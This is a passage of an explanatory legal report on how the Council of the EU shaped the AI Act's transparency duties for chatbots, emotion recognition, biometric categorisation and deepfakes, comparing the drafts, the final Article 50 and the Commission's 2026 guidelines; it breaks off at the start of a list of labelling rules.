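# The Council of the EU and the AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes

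## How the Council formed its position on the transparency article

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states without needing national laws to implement it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a bank decide on a loan. Most other AI systems face few obligations or none. One short article applies across these risk levels and requires companies and authorities to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, a system that reads their emotions or a realistic fake video. It was Article 52 in the drafts and became Article 50 in the final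 law.

The transparency article is separate from the high-risk rules because AI systems can deceive people even when little is at stake. A chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries makes no important decisions about anyone, but a customer may still mistake it for a person. Governments gave this reason in recital 70 of the text that became their common position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no duties.) According to recital 70, systems that talk to people or generate content may pose "specific risks of impersonation or deception", whether or not they count as high-risk. For high-risk systems, the transparency duties apply in addition to the other duties.

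The governments of the member states legislate through the Council of the EU. Each sends one minister, who for the AI Act was the telecommunications minister. A law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Council and the directly elected European Parliament. National officials first go through the draft article by article, in this case in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, then approves their text before it reaches the ministers. The member states take turns holding the Presidency for six months each. The country in the chair has considerable influence over the text because it collects the others' comments, writes "compromise texts" in response and later negotiates with Parliament for the Council.

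### The Commission's starting point

The Commission's Article 52 contained three duties. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, had to design any system that interacts with people so that those people would know it was AI. The other two duties applied to users, meaning the businesses, authorities or people operating a system, now called "deployers" in the law. Users of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems, which infer feelings or sort people into groups from data about their bodies, had to inform the people exposed to them. Users of a system that makes deepfakes had to disclose that the content was artificial.

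Each duty had exceptions, mostly for the police. A final paragraph kept the high-risk rules unchanged. The Commission did not specify when a notice had to appear or what it had to look like.

### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

Portugal held the Presidency when the proposal arrived and ran several meetings and workshops on it between April and June 2021. Slovenia followed and produced the Council's first redraft in November 2021, which revised only Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes. Slovenia also wrote a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that a later French text proposed to delete it. Article 52 itself stayed as the Commission had written it.

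The French Presidency was the first to change the transparency article. By 11 February 2022, the Council's secretariat had compiled written comments from 21 governments on Articles 30 to 85, including the transparency article, in a working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). On 15 February, the French Presidency circulated its version of Articles 40 to 52, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). It reworded the chatbot notice, added safeguards for third parties to the biometric notice, and removed the deepfake exception for free expression and the arts. It also added paragraph 3a, which specified how and when people must receive the information.

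The working party discussed the French text on 22 February. Agence Europe's account, *French Presidency of EU Council wants to strengthen role of European Artificial Intelligence Committee*, covers technical standards, the Commission's powers and emergency use by the police, but not chatbots or deepfakes.

Estonia did have views on them. Its written comments, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* working paper of 20 April 2022, contain three objections to the French draft and one large request:

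- The new chatbot wording was too prescriptive, and providers should choose for themselves how to inform people.
- A "reasonable person" test for when AI is obvious might fail people who know little about the technology.
- The exception for the arts should stay. Estonia asked whether computer-generated imagery in films would otherwise need a label.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated content, text included, should have to disclose it. Estonia's reasons were human dignity, fake news, and spam and harassment by social media bots.

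The Council did not take up the last idea in 2022, although a narrower duty for AI-written text did end up in the law.

On 15 June, two days before the working party met, the French Presidency circulated its consolidated version of the whole act, according to Statewatch's *EU* news item on the document. In the articles, the Presidency highlighted changes to testing schemes and penalties but none to Article 52.

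The Czech Presidency took over in July and led four more rounds. It opened with a policy debate on what it considered the main unsettled issues, which were the definition of AI, the high-risk classification, governance and enforcement, and the exclusion of national security, but not transparency. A second compromise text followed on 20 July. The third came in two halves. The later half, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of 23 September 2022, replaced the "reasonable person" with a benchmark from consumer law and moved the language on free expression into recital 70. Belgium's comments on that half, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* working paper of 10 October 2022, cover Articles 51 and 53 but not Article 52, the transparency article.

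The fourth text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of 19 October 2022, brought back an exception for creative and satirical works in a new form. After two more working party meetings, on 25 October and 8 November, the Czech Presidency drew up the final version. Coreper agreed unanimously on 18 November to send it to ministers without changes. On 6 December 2022 the ministers adopted it, again unanimously, as the Council's "general approach", its position for the talks with Parliament.

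The Council was unanimous, although the treaties required only a qualified majority. For the transparency article, this probably reflects little controversy more than hard bargaining. Estonia cared about the article, and other governments may have pressed points in the February comments, but agreement on the file never depended on it. In its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), the Council highlighted only one change to the article, the separate notice for emotion recognition.

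### From the general approach to the law

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, took place the same day. The timetable in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of October 2023 lists further trilogues on 18 July, 2 and 3 October and 24 October. Before the last trilogue, held in December, the Spanish Presidency asked Coreper to confirm passages in Article 52 on which the negotiators already agreed (Council of the EU, follow-up note, 2023). Parliament and Council reached a political deal on 9 December 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The Council adopted the law on 21 May 2024 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU*).

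The transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. The 2026 amendments, however, give older systems longer to comply with the duty to mark AI output. The Council's general approach had proposed that the Act as a whole apply three years after its entry into force.

### Timing, clarity and accessibility

The Council added paragraph 3a, which applies to every notice in the article. The French draft of February 2022 required the information to be given in a "clear and visible" manner, at the latest when a person first interacts with the system or is first exposed to it. By April the Presidency had replaced "visible" with "distinguishable". It gave no reason, but the new word suits a telephone bot or a cloned voice better, because a spoken warning can stand out but cannot be seen.

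Under the timing rule, a company cannot wait until the end of a chat to disclose that the agent was software. On a plain reading, a disclosure in the closing credits of a deepfake video also comes too late for someone who has just watched it. But the paragraph sets a deadline only for the first notice and does not require it to be repeated, so it gives no express protection to a person who joins a conversation halfway through or forgets the notice.

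This rule became Article 50(5) of the final law almost word for word. The wording quoted in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper commissioned by the technology industry, matches the general approach on both clarity and timing. Barata Mir argues that authorities should apply the rule flexibly, according to context and to what the technology allows. The general approach and the final law leave room for this, since neither prescribes an icon, a form of words or a length. The Commission gave more detail in its guidelines on Article 50, dated 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply. The guidelines cover the individual duties in separate chapters (European Commission, 2026).

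The Council's 2022 text mentions accessibility only in recital 70, which calls for notices in formats accessible to people with disabilities. The Council kept this sentence from the Commission's 2021 text. In the final law, accessibility is also part of the binding text, where Article 50(5) requires notices to respect the applicable accessibility requirements, as the digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) points out in its submission to the Commission.

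### Why a notice does not make a use lawful

The Council also wrote in recital 70 that compliance with the information duties should not be read as a sign that the system or its output is lawful under the AI Act, other EU law or national law. For example, a shop may satisfy the transparency article by hanging up a sign that says its cameras sort customers by age, but it still needs a legal basis under data protection law to process the images. Similarly, a deepfake can be defamatory even if it is labelled.

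The principle would arguably hold without the recital, since Article 52 does not authorise any practice. Stating it mattered because the article covers some of the most contested uses of AI, including emotion recognition, and a duty to disclose a practice can easily be mistaken for permission to engage in it. The law repeats the principle in recital 137, so it remains guidance for interpretation rather than a separate rule.

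The last paragraph of the Commission's article said only that the notice duties did not affect the high-risk requirements. In its general approach, the Council added that these duties also do not displace other transparency obligations on users under EU or national law. Article 50(6) keeps that addition.

### Fines

Article 71 of the general approach set fines for breaching the transparency article at up to €20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling was 2% of turnover. The Czech Presidency's third compromise text had introduced a list of the breaches that would attract fines of this size, but the list left out Article 52, the transparency article. The Presidency added it a month later and described its absence as an omission.

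The final law is milder on large companies than the Council's text. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks up to €30 million, where the Council's text would have allowed €40 million. Small firms face higher fines than under the Council's text, even though the law caps their fines at the lower of the two figures, in practice 3% of turnover. A firm with sales of €5 million faces up to €150,000 instead of the Council's €100,000.

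These amounts are maximums. National authorities would set the actual fine, and the Council of the EU listed factors they should weigh, including the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the offender did to put it right. The Council left each member state to decide whether its own public bodies could be fined at all. It also told governments to take account of personal, non-professional use when setting penalties. This mattered because the general approach exempted private individuals from the act's other obligations but not from the transparency duties. The final law exempts them from both. Anyone who suspected a breach could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act.

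### The duties and who bears them

The law divides the duties between providers and deployers, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains in its guide to the Commission's guidelines. Two of these duties have no counterpart in the Council's 2022 text.

| Duty | Who bears it | General approach, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Article 52(1) | Article 50(1) |
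| Mark AI output in machine-readable form | Provider | None | Article 50(2) |
| Inform people exposed to biometric categorisation | Deployer | Article 52(2) | Article 50(3) |
| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition | Deployer | Article 52(2a) | Article 50(3) |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Article 52(3) | Article 50(4) |
| Disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | None | Article 50(4) |
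| Give the information clearly and in time | Whoever owes the notice | Article 52(3a) | Article 50(5) |

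## Notices about chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The Commission, the Council and Parliament agreed that chatbots should come with a notice. They disagreed on when a provider may leave it out and what else it should contain. The notices for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation were more contentious, mainly because of police use of these systems.

### The test for what is obvious

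In its 2021 proposal, the Commission waived the chatbot notice where the use of AI was "obvious from the circumstances and the context of use", but did not specify to whom it had to be obvious. It would be obvious to the chatbot's developer but might not be to a first-time customer.

Under the Council's general approach, the AI counted as obvious if it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", with the circumstances and context still taken into account.

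The AI Act's test of what is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person draws on EU consumer law. In 1998 the Court of Justice decided *Gut Springenheide*, a German dispute over egg boxes labelled "six-grain" when the six grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The Court held that whether the label was misleading depended on the expectations of an average consumer with those same qualities. The EU later included this standard in its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm the link and call for a consistent interpretation.

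The test is objective, so a provider cannot escape the duty by showing that its regular users knew they were talking to software, and having been fooled is not enough for a complainant to win. Authorities and courts can also draw on existing case law, but it concerns labels and sales methods, and an ordinary shopper's ability to read a label changes little from year to year. What is obvious about a chatbot can shift in either direction, because people are becoming more familiar with chatbots while chatbots are becoming harder to tell from humans. The test also does not meet Estonia's objection on behalf of people who know little about the technology.

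### Age and disability

In recital 70, the Council of the EU asked providers to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, to the extent that a system is meant to interact with them too. Article 52 does not mention such people.

Read literally, the recital and the article do not conflict. The recital is about "implementing" the obligation, which suggests a provider who already owes a notice and has to word it so that a child, for example, can understand it. But on this reading, if an average adult would see through a bot, the provider owes no notice at all, even to a nine-year-old who is taken in by it.

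Consumer law allows a more protective reading. Under the 2005 directive, if a trader targets a particular group, the benchmark is the average member of that group. A similar rule covers practices that foreseeably distort the behaviour only of people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. By analogy, the nature of a homework bot for ten-year-olds would have to be obvious to an average ten-year-old. This seems the better reading, since the Council took its test from consumer law. But for a service open to everyone, such as a railway's chatbot, the average user is an ordinary adult, and the Council did not settle whether the test should assume a less perceptive user because some passengers are very old or very young.

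### Parliament's longer notice

In its amendments of 14 June 2023, the European Parliament (2023) kept the Commission's open wording on what is obvious and focused on the content of the notice. "Where appropriate and relevant", the notice would also have covered which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw the system, who was responsible for its decisions, and people's rights to object, to seek an explanation and to go to court.

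There is a good argument for notices that also explain how to contest a decision, because someone whose complaint a bot has just rejected gains much more from that than from knowing it was a bot. However, the chatbot duty also covers systems that make no decisions, and most people would not read a long legal notice on a parcel-tracking bot. The provider may also not know who at its client's office is responsible for a decision.

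None of these additions made it into Article 50(1), which requires only that people be told they are interacting with AI. Some of the ideas were kept in the rules on high-risk systems. Deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. Parliament also wanted an explicit right to a judicial remedy, but according to a footnote in the Council of the EU's negotiating note of 17 October 2023, the member states considered it unnecessary because national law already provided one.

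The Council's test for what counts as obvious went into the law unchanged. The negotiators added one word to the duty, which now covers systems intended to interact "directly" with people.

### Three chatbots under the Council's text

Suppose a bank buys a support bot from a software company. The bot answers questions about cards and transfers under the name Anna, next to a photograph of a smiling woman. Bank employees also answer customers in chat windows, so an attentive customer could easily mistake Anna for one of them. Because it is not obvious that Anna is a bot, the software company, as the provider, has to build in a notice. If the bank had the bot developed and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider and has to do this itself. A bank that only uses someone else's product has no duty under this paragraph, and the Council did not address what happens if the bank's page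 design hides the vendor's notice.

A police chatbot that takes reports of stolen bicycles must tell users that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises to "detect, prevent, investigate and prosecute criminal offences", but both the Commission and the Council limited this exception so that the duty still covers systems the public can use to report a crime. This limit makes sense because the police have no investigative reason to deceive a victim, who may well prefer to describe a crime to a human officer.

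Detectives might run a bot that poses as a buyer in a chat group where people sell stolen card numbers, and a notice would end the operation. The bot is exempt from identifying itself only if the law authorises the system for this purpose. The Council also added a condition that the Commission's chatbot paragraph lacked, "appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties". Third parties would include members of the group who have done nothing wrong but whose messages the bot reads and stores. The Council did not specify any safeguards, so whether the police need a judge's approval or must delete bystanders' data depends on national law. The condition does not help the suspect, who is not a third party and has to rely on the rules of criminal procedure. Article 50(1) keeps the exception, the condition and the special rule for reporting bots.

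### The biometric notices

An organisation that uses an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system, such as a shop that uses software to scan customers' faces for irritation, must notify the people exposed to it. In recital 70, the Council listed possible biometric categories, from hair colour and tattoos to ethnic origin and sexual or political orientation. People exposed to these systems do not type anything into them and may never see a screen, so they are unlikely to find out about the systems without a notice.

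The Commission had covered emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in one paragraph. The Council kept biometric categorisation in paragraph 2 and moved emotion recognition to a new paragraph 2a. In its cover note to ministers, the Council listed paragraph 2a among the changes that increase transparency, because it "puts emphasis on" the duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition.

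The Commission's 2021 proposal already required people to be told when emotion recognition was used on them. Its police exception covered only "AI systems used for biometric categorisation", so a police force that scanned faces for signs of nervousness would have had to tell people. The Council's paragraph 2a repeats the duty but exempts emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing and investigating crime, subject to safeguards for third parties. The new paragraph therefore required no notice that the Commission's text had not already required, and it released the police from a duty. The cover note's summary of paragraph 2a does not mention the exemption.

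The Council may have regarded the gap in the Commission's exception as an oversight, since emotion recognition and biometric categorisation appeared in the same paragraph. But there are reasons to treat them differently. Sorting footage by hair colour or clothing can help officers find a suspect a witness has described, whereas emotion recognition is a guess about the state of mind of whoever is in view.

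### The October 2023 bargaining

By the autumn of 2023 the institutions were arguing about whether the police should be allowed to use emotion recognition at all. Parliament wanted to ban it in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. In a note of 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue, the Spanish Presidency outlined possible compromises ("landing zones") without draft wording and asked the ambassadors in Coreper for early feedback on them.

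For emotion recognition, the Council of the EU's note contains two options:

- A ban on specific uses in all four areas. It would apply only to systems targeted at individuals, so the screening of crowds would fall outside it, and there would be exemptions for medical and safety reasons and for "possibly beneficial" uses.
- A ban on specific uses in workplaces and education only. Police and border authorities could continue to use emotion recognition as a high-risk technology, as the Council's mandate provided.

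The Presidency suggested keeping all but two of the police exceptions that the Council had introduced. The two concerned the registration of police systems in a public database and older large-scale IT systems. The exceptions to keep included the exemption from telling people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. If the ambassadors had chosen the second option, the police would therefore have kept both the technology and the right to use it without notice.

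Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list"), published on the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists the Council's demands from the December trilogue. The Council wanted to ban emotion recognition only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The list also has a section on police exceptions, but the transparency article is not in it, which suggests that the exemption from the notices was no longer in dispute.

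The final law bans emotion recognition in those two areas, with the same exceptions, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. In Article 50(3), the negotiators merged the two biometric notices back into one paragraph. This removed the separate paragraph that the Council had presented as a gain in transparency, but kept its police exemption. The negotiators also required deployers to process personal data in line with EU data protection law and exempted uses to comply with EU law. Parliament's version would have required deployers to get people's consent before processing their biometric data.

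| Must the police tell people? | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Yes | No, if the law permits the use | Police use banned | No, if the law permits the use |
| Biometric categorisation | No, if the law permits the use | No, if the law permits the use | Categorisation by protected traits largely banned; otherwise no, if the law permits the use | No, if the law permits the use |

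Parliament got more of what it wanted on biometric categorisation itself. The Council had wanted to allow sorting people by traits such as political opinion or religion where these had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. The final law bans systems that use biometric data to infer such traits about individuals, but it still allows the police to categorise biometric data in some cases.

### The arguments over police secrecy

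The governments never published a specific defence of the exemption in paragraph 2a. In the cover note, the Council of the EU justified its police amendments in general terms, saying that the police needed an "appropriate level of flexibility" in using high-risk AI and that the law had to respect the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. This is convincing for covert work, since a suspect who sees a sign about emotion recognition at the entrance to a building can stay away. The safeguards for third parties are meant to protect everyone else.

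But the exemption is broader than this argument, because it applies whether or not a notice would harm an investigation. If national law permits the police to use emotion recognition on all passengers in a railway station, the police need not inform any of them, even though nearly all are third parties and a general sign would reveal little about any particular case. The passengers' protection then depends on the safeguards, which the Council left undefined.

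Data protection authorities objected to emotion recognition and biometric categorisation themselves, and did not consider a notice an adequate remedy. In the EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the board of national data protection authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it, with narrow exceptions such as health. They also recommended banning biometric systems that categorise people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, according to Digital Watch's *EU data protection bodies call for ban on use of AI*.

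The governments wanted to regulate these systems instead of banning them. In the October 2023 note, the Presidency proposed to classify as high-risk anything removed from Parliament's list of bans, and raised the possibility of outside checks before such systems went on the market. Data protection law would also continue to apply. These are real constraints, but they govern dealings between the manufacturer, the police and the supervisory authorities, and someone who does not know that a camera has assessed their mood is unlikely to complain about a breach.

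According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the 2026 amendments postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, whereas Articles 50(1) and 50(3) have applied since 2 August 2026 as planned. For about sixteen months, a shop that uses emotion recognition has to put up a notice but does not have to meet most of the high-risk requirements. A police force that lawfully uses it for investigations does not have to do either under the AI Act, although data protection law still applies.

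Rights groups criticised the Council's position more bluntly. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, told Henning that the member states apparently wanted to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable. She acknowledged that the December deal had far more bans than the Commission's proposal, but criticised its many loopholes and exceptions. Henning also notes that many researchers strongly doubt that emotion recognition works. Those doubts weaken the case for secrecy in particular. The police can plausibly say they need to hide a tool that identifies suspects, but if the tool mostly produces false alarms, hiding it protects little and makes its errors harder to challenge. In its October note, the Presidency called biometric categorisation "an important tool" for the police, but made no such claim for emotion recognition.

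### The Commission's reading in 2026

In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission would limit the exception for "obvious" cases to those in which there is "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the expected audience, and the provider has to demonstrate this. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if every player can tell what they are. Helpdesk chatbots do not qualify if users may take their replies for human.

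The bank's chatbot, Anna, would therefore need a notice, and the word "assistant" or a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary where Anna gives financial advice or handles complaints. Anna must also disclose that it is an AI system when a customer asks. The Commission expects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings on someone's behalf, to also disclose whom they are acting for, although this goes beyond the wording of the article.

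In the guidelines, the Commission also answers the question the Council left open about vulnerable people. It starts with the average member of the audience and expects less of that person if children, older people or people with disabilities are likely to be among the users. If the general public can use a system and its nature is less obvious to vulnerable users, the provider cannot rely on the exception. This protects the railway's oldest and youngest passengers, but it is hard to reconcile with a test based on one reasonably well-informed person. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could take a different view.

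Deployers of biometric systems have to tell people that the system is operating, but the AI Act does not require them to explain why, though data protection law may. One of the Commission's examples is a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room, informing visitors that cameras capture their faces to assign them to an age group. The duty covers all biometric categorisation within the act's definition, whether or not it is high-risk. It also applies when a deployer analyses recordings afterwards, so a museum that decides months later to run old footage through such a system could have difficulty informing the visitors who were filmed.

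The Commission reads the police exception in the chatbot paragraph fairly broadly. It gives an AI undercover agent as an example and extends the exception to other public authorities, provided the law authorises them to use the system against crime. The law does not have to name the particular system. If an authority also uses the same bot for ordinary enquiries, it must inform the people who make them.

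The conditions for secret emotion recognition are even looser than those for covert chatbots. The chatbot exception covers systems "authorised" by law, while the biometric one covers systems "permitted" by law. According to the European Commission, this means that covert chatbots need a law explicitly authorising their use without a notice, whereas general rules on police powers can be enough for biometric systems. The difference in wording dates from the 2021 proposal, which applied the lower threshold only to biometric categorisation. The Council extended it to emotion recognition.

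## Labelling deepfakes, and the exception for art and satire

In Article 52(3), the Council kept the Commission's description of a deepfake but rewrote the exception for art and satire. It also wanted private individuals to label their deepfakes. Neither the Commission nor Parliament proposed this, and the final law does not require it.

### What counts as a deepfake

The Council of the EU defined a deepfake within the labelling duty itself, as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that "appreciably resembles" existing people, things, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Content must meet both conditions. A cartoon of a prime minister fails the second because viewers would not mistake it for real. A photorealistic portrait of someone who never lived may look authentic, but it does not resemble an existing person in the ordinary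 sense of the words.

Parliament wanted to limit the definition of deepfakes to content in which people appear, without their consent, to say or do things they never said or did. In May 2023, three weeks before Parliament voted, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and US share prices briefly dipped. The picture showed nobody saying or doing anything, so Parliament's rule would hardly have applied to it, whereas the Council's covers places and events. However, Parliament's deepfake duty included text, which the Council's did not.

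Article 3(60) of the law follows the Council's version closely. The word "appreciably" moved to recital 134, which probably changes little, since the European Commission's 2026 guidelines still expect a high level of similarity. The guidelines do read the word "existing" loosely, requiring only that the subject could plausibly exist. The invented portrait can therefore be a deepfake after all, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. This makes practical sense, because an invented eyewitness can mislead people just as a real one can. But it gives the word "existing" very little effect, and a court might not accept it.

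The Council used a reasonably well-informed person as the standard for chatbots but left the words "to a person" unchanged in the deepfake paragraph. The European Commission concludes that the standard for deepfakes is not the average viewer. A deepfake may need a label even if it would deceive only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or older people. The maker's intentions are irrelevant.

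Small edits do not normally turn a picture into a deepfake. The Commission's examples include correcting colours and removing a passer-by, although heavily editing the background of a news photograph may make it a deepfake. A real car in front of an AI-made landscape is acceptable in an advertisement, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. A film needs no label for showing real actors in an artificial prairie, but it needs some disclosure if an actor has been digitally made to look younger.

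### Who has to disclose, and what

The deployer must label a deepfake. A company that built the voice-cloning tool used to make it does not have to label it under this provision, and neither does a platform that only carries the result. The European Commission adds that if a staff designer uses AI to make a deepfake, the deployer is the employer, not the designer. A firm that orders an advertisement and leaves all decisions about AI to the agency is not a deployer. A company outside the EU is a deployer if it uses a deepfake of a celebrity in an advertisement shown in the EU.

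The law requires the deployer to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the content. The Council did not ask deployers to say what AI had changed or who made the content. Parliament wanted them to name the maker where possible. This would have helped victims find the person responsible, but it would also have exposed anonymous critics of the powerful.

### The exception for art and satire

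The Commission's 2021 proposal waived the label where the use was "necessary" for freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences, subject to safeguards for third parties. The French Presidency deleted this exception, and the Czech Presidency restored it in a new form. The general approach replaced the necessity test with an exemption for any deepfake that is part of an "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work or programme", again with safeguards for third parties.

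The Council of the EU's wording was an improvement for comedians and film-makers. They no longer had to show that a label would interfere with their freedom of expression, only that the audience could see what kind of work it was. The exception became narrower for everyone else. A newspaper or campaign group could have tried to rely on the Commission's wording for an unlabelled deepfake in a factual report, but the Council's wording would not cover such a report because it is not evidently satire or fiction. They could still have cited the general language on free expression that the Council left in recital 70, but it would not have exempted them from labelling.

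Parliament kept the Commission's exception and added a lighter duty for evidently creative or satirical works. Their makers would have had to disclose the deepfake clearly and visibly, without hampering the display of the work. The final law keeps this lighter duty but drops the Commission's exception. Under Article 50(4), the maker of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional "or analogous" work must disclose the deepfake in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The safeguards for third parties are now only in recital 134.

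### A satirical sketch under the four texts

Suppose a weekly comedy programme shows real footage of a finance minister at a lectern, but the writers have used AI to clone her voice. She says in all seriousness that she will pay off the national debt with scratch cards, and her lips match the words. A viewer who has just switched on might believe it, so the sketch probably meets the definition in all four texts.

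Under the Commission's proposal, the broadcaster could have argued that the sketch was a necessary exercise of free expression. It would probably have won, but a regulator could have replied that a small caption would not spoil the joke. The producers would have had to weigh that risk before every broadcast.

Under the Council's text, the sketch needs no label because the programme is evidently satirical. The Council did not define the safeguards, so the minister keeps whatever protection national law gives her voice and reputation. Parliament's version would have required an unobtrusive notice unless the broadcaster could rely on the older exception for free expression in the same paragraph, whereas the final law requires the notice in any case.

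The exception for evident satire is somewhat circular, because a joke that everyone recognises does not "falsely appear" authentic and so is not a deepfake. The European Commission accepts that content may fall outside the definition if the audience does not expect it to be authentic, but it also lists a satirical image of a politician among the deepfakes that need the lighter disclosure. The exception therefore matters mainly for works such as a sketch that shows a realistic clip in a programme that is plainly comedy.

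The Council had a good argument for exempting satire from labelling. A human impressionist can imitate the minister without any notice, and a compulsory caption forces the comedian to explain the joke. But if the broadcaster posts twenty seconds of the sketch on social media, without the studio audience and the opening titles, the satire may no longer be evident, and then even the Council's text would require a label. A viewer who cuts out and posts the same clip has not used an AI system and has no duty to label it, so the clip would carry a label only if the original sketch had one inside the picture. This is the best reason for preferring the law to the Council's version, although the law does not require the label to be inside the picture when the work is evidently satire.

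In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the lighter rules for art and satire strictly. Ambiguous works do not qualify, and the Commission treats a work that both informs and entertains as informative. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor qualifies, but realistic AI-made Holocaust scenes on social media do not.

### Private individuals

The Commission's definition of a "user" left out private individuals by excluding personal, non-professional activity. The Council of the EU removed that exclusion and wrote a separate rule in Article 2(8), which freed people who use AI for purely personal purposes from all obligations "except Article 52". This created a new duty for anyone making deepfakes as a hobby, although the cover note to ministers presents the change as a clarification.

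The Council's rule was logical, because a convincing fake misleads its viewers just as much whether an advertising agency or a teenager made it. But the rule also covered deepfakes that were never published, so a man who animated a photograph of his late grandmother for a family party would have had to label the video. No authority could have enforced the rule in such cases, and few people would have wanted it enforced.

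Article 2(10) of the law keeps the exemption for personal use but drops the words that preserved the transparency duties. According to the European Commission, the exemption covers even deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. A voter could therefore make a realistic video of a candidate admitting to fraud and post it publicly just before an election without having to label it. The exemption doesn't cover a voter acting for a campaign or another organisation, or an influencer who regularly earns money from such videos.

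The candidate can still sue for defamation, and the provider of the AI tool must still build a machine-readable mark into the video. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent markings on deceptive images and videos among the measures the largest platforms may take against systemic risks. Data protection law may also apply to the voter. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on the internet for an indefinite number of people was not a purely personal activity. If the Court read the AI Act the same way, publicly posted deepfakes would need labels after all.

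| Text | Exception for expression | Does the sketch need a label? | Must a private person label a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Use necessary for free expression or the arts | Probably not | No |
| Council, 2022 | Evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works | No | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| Parliament, 2023 | The Commission's exception, plus lighter disclosure for evident art and satire | Yes, an unobtrusive one, unless the broader exception applies | No |
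| AI Act, 2024 | Lighter disclosure for evident art and satire | Yes, an unobtrusive one | No |

### AI-written text on matters of public interest

The second part of Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

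This formula is in neither the Council's general approach nor Parliament's amendments, so the negotiators must have written it during the trilogues. Parliament is the more likely source. Its deepfake paragraph already covered text, whereas the Council had not taken up Estonia's wider request in 2022. The exception in the law also closely resembles one that Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, suggested in April 2022. They proposed that systems that write news articles and similar texts should count as high-risk unless the text underwent human review and someone was liable or editorially responsible for it.

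The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly in its guidelines. Its examples include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision, a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease, and a weather service's storm warning on social media. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

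The human review must include fact-checking, and a spell-check or quick approval does not count. The exception lapses if AI rewrites part of an article's substance after an editor has signed it off. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

A newspaper whose editors check its articles can therefore publish AI-written ones without telling its readers. The justification is that readers can hold someone to account for mistakes, which matters more than how the first draft was written. The exception does little for readers who want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading. The duty to label falls mostly on websites that publish AI text unchecked, which are probably also the least likely to comply.

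### What the label looks like

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out the details of the label. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have to convince the national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

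For deployers, the European Commission sets out these main rules:

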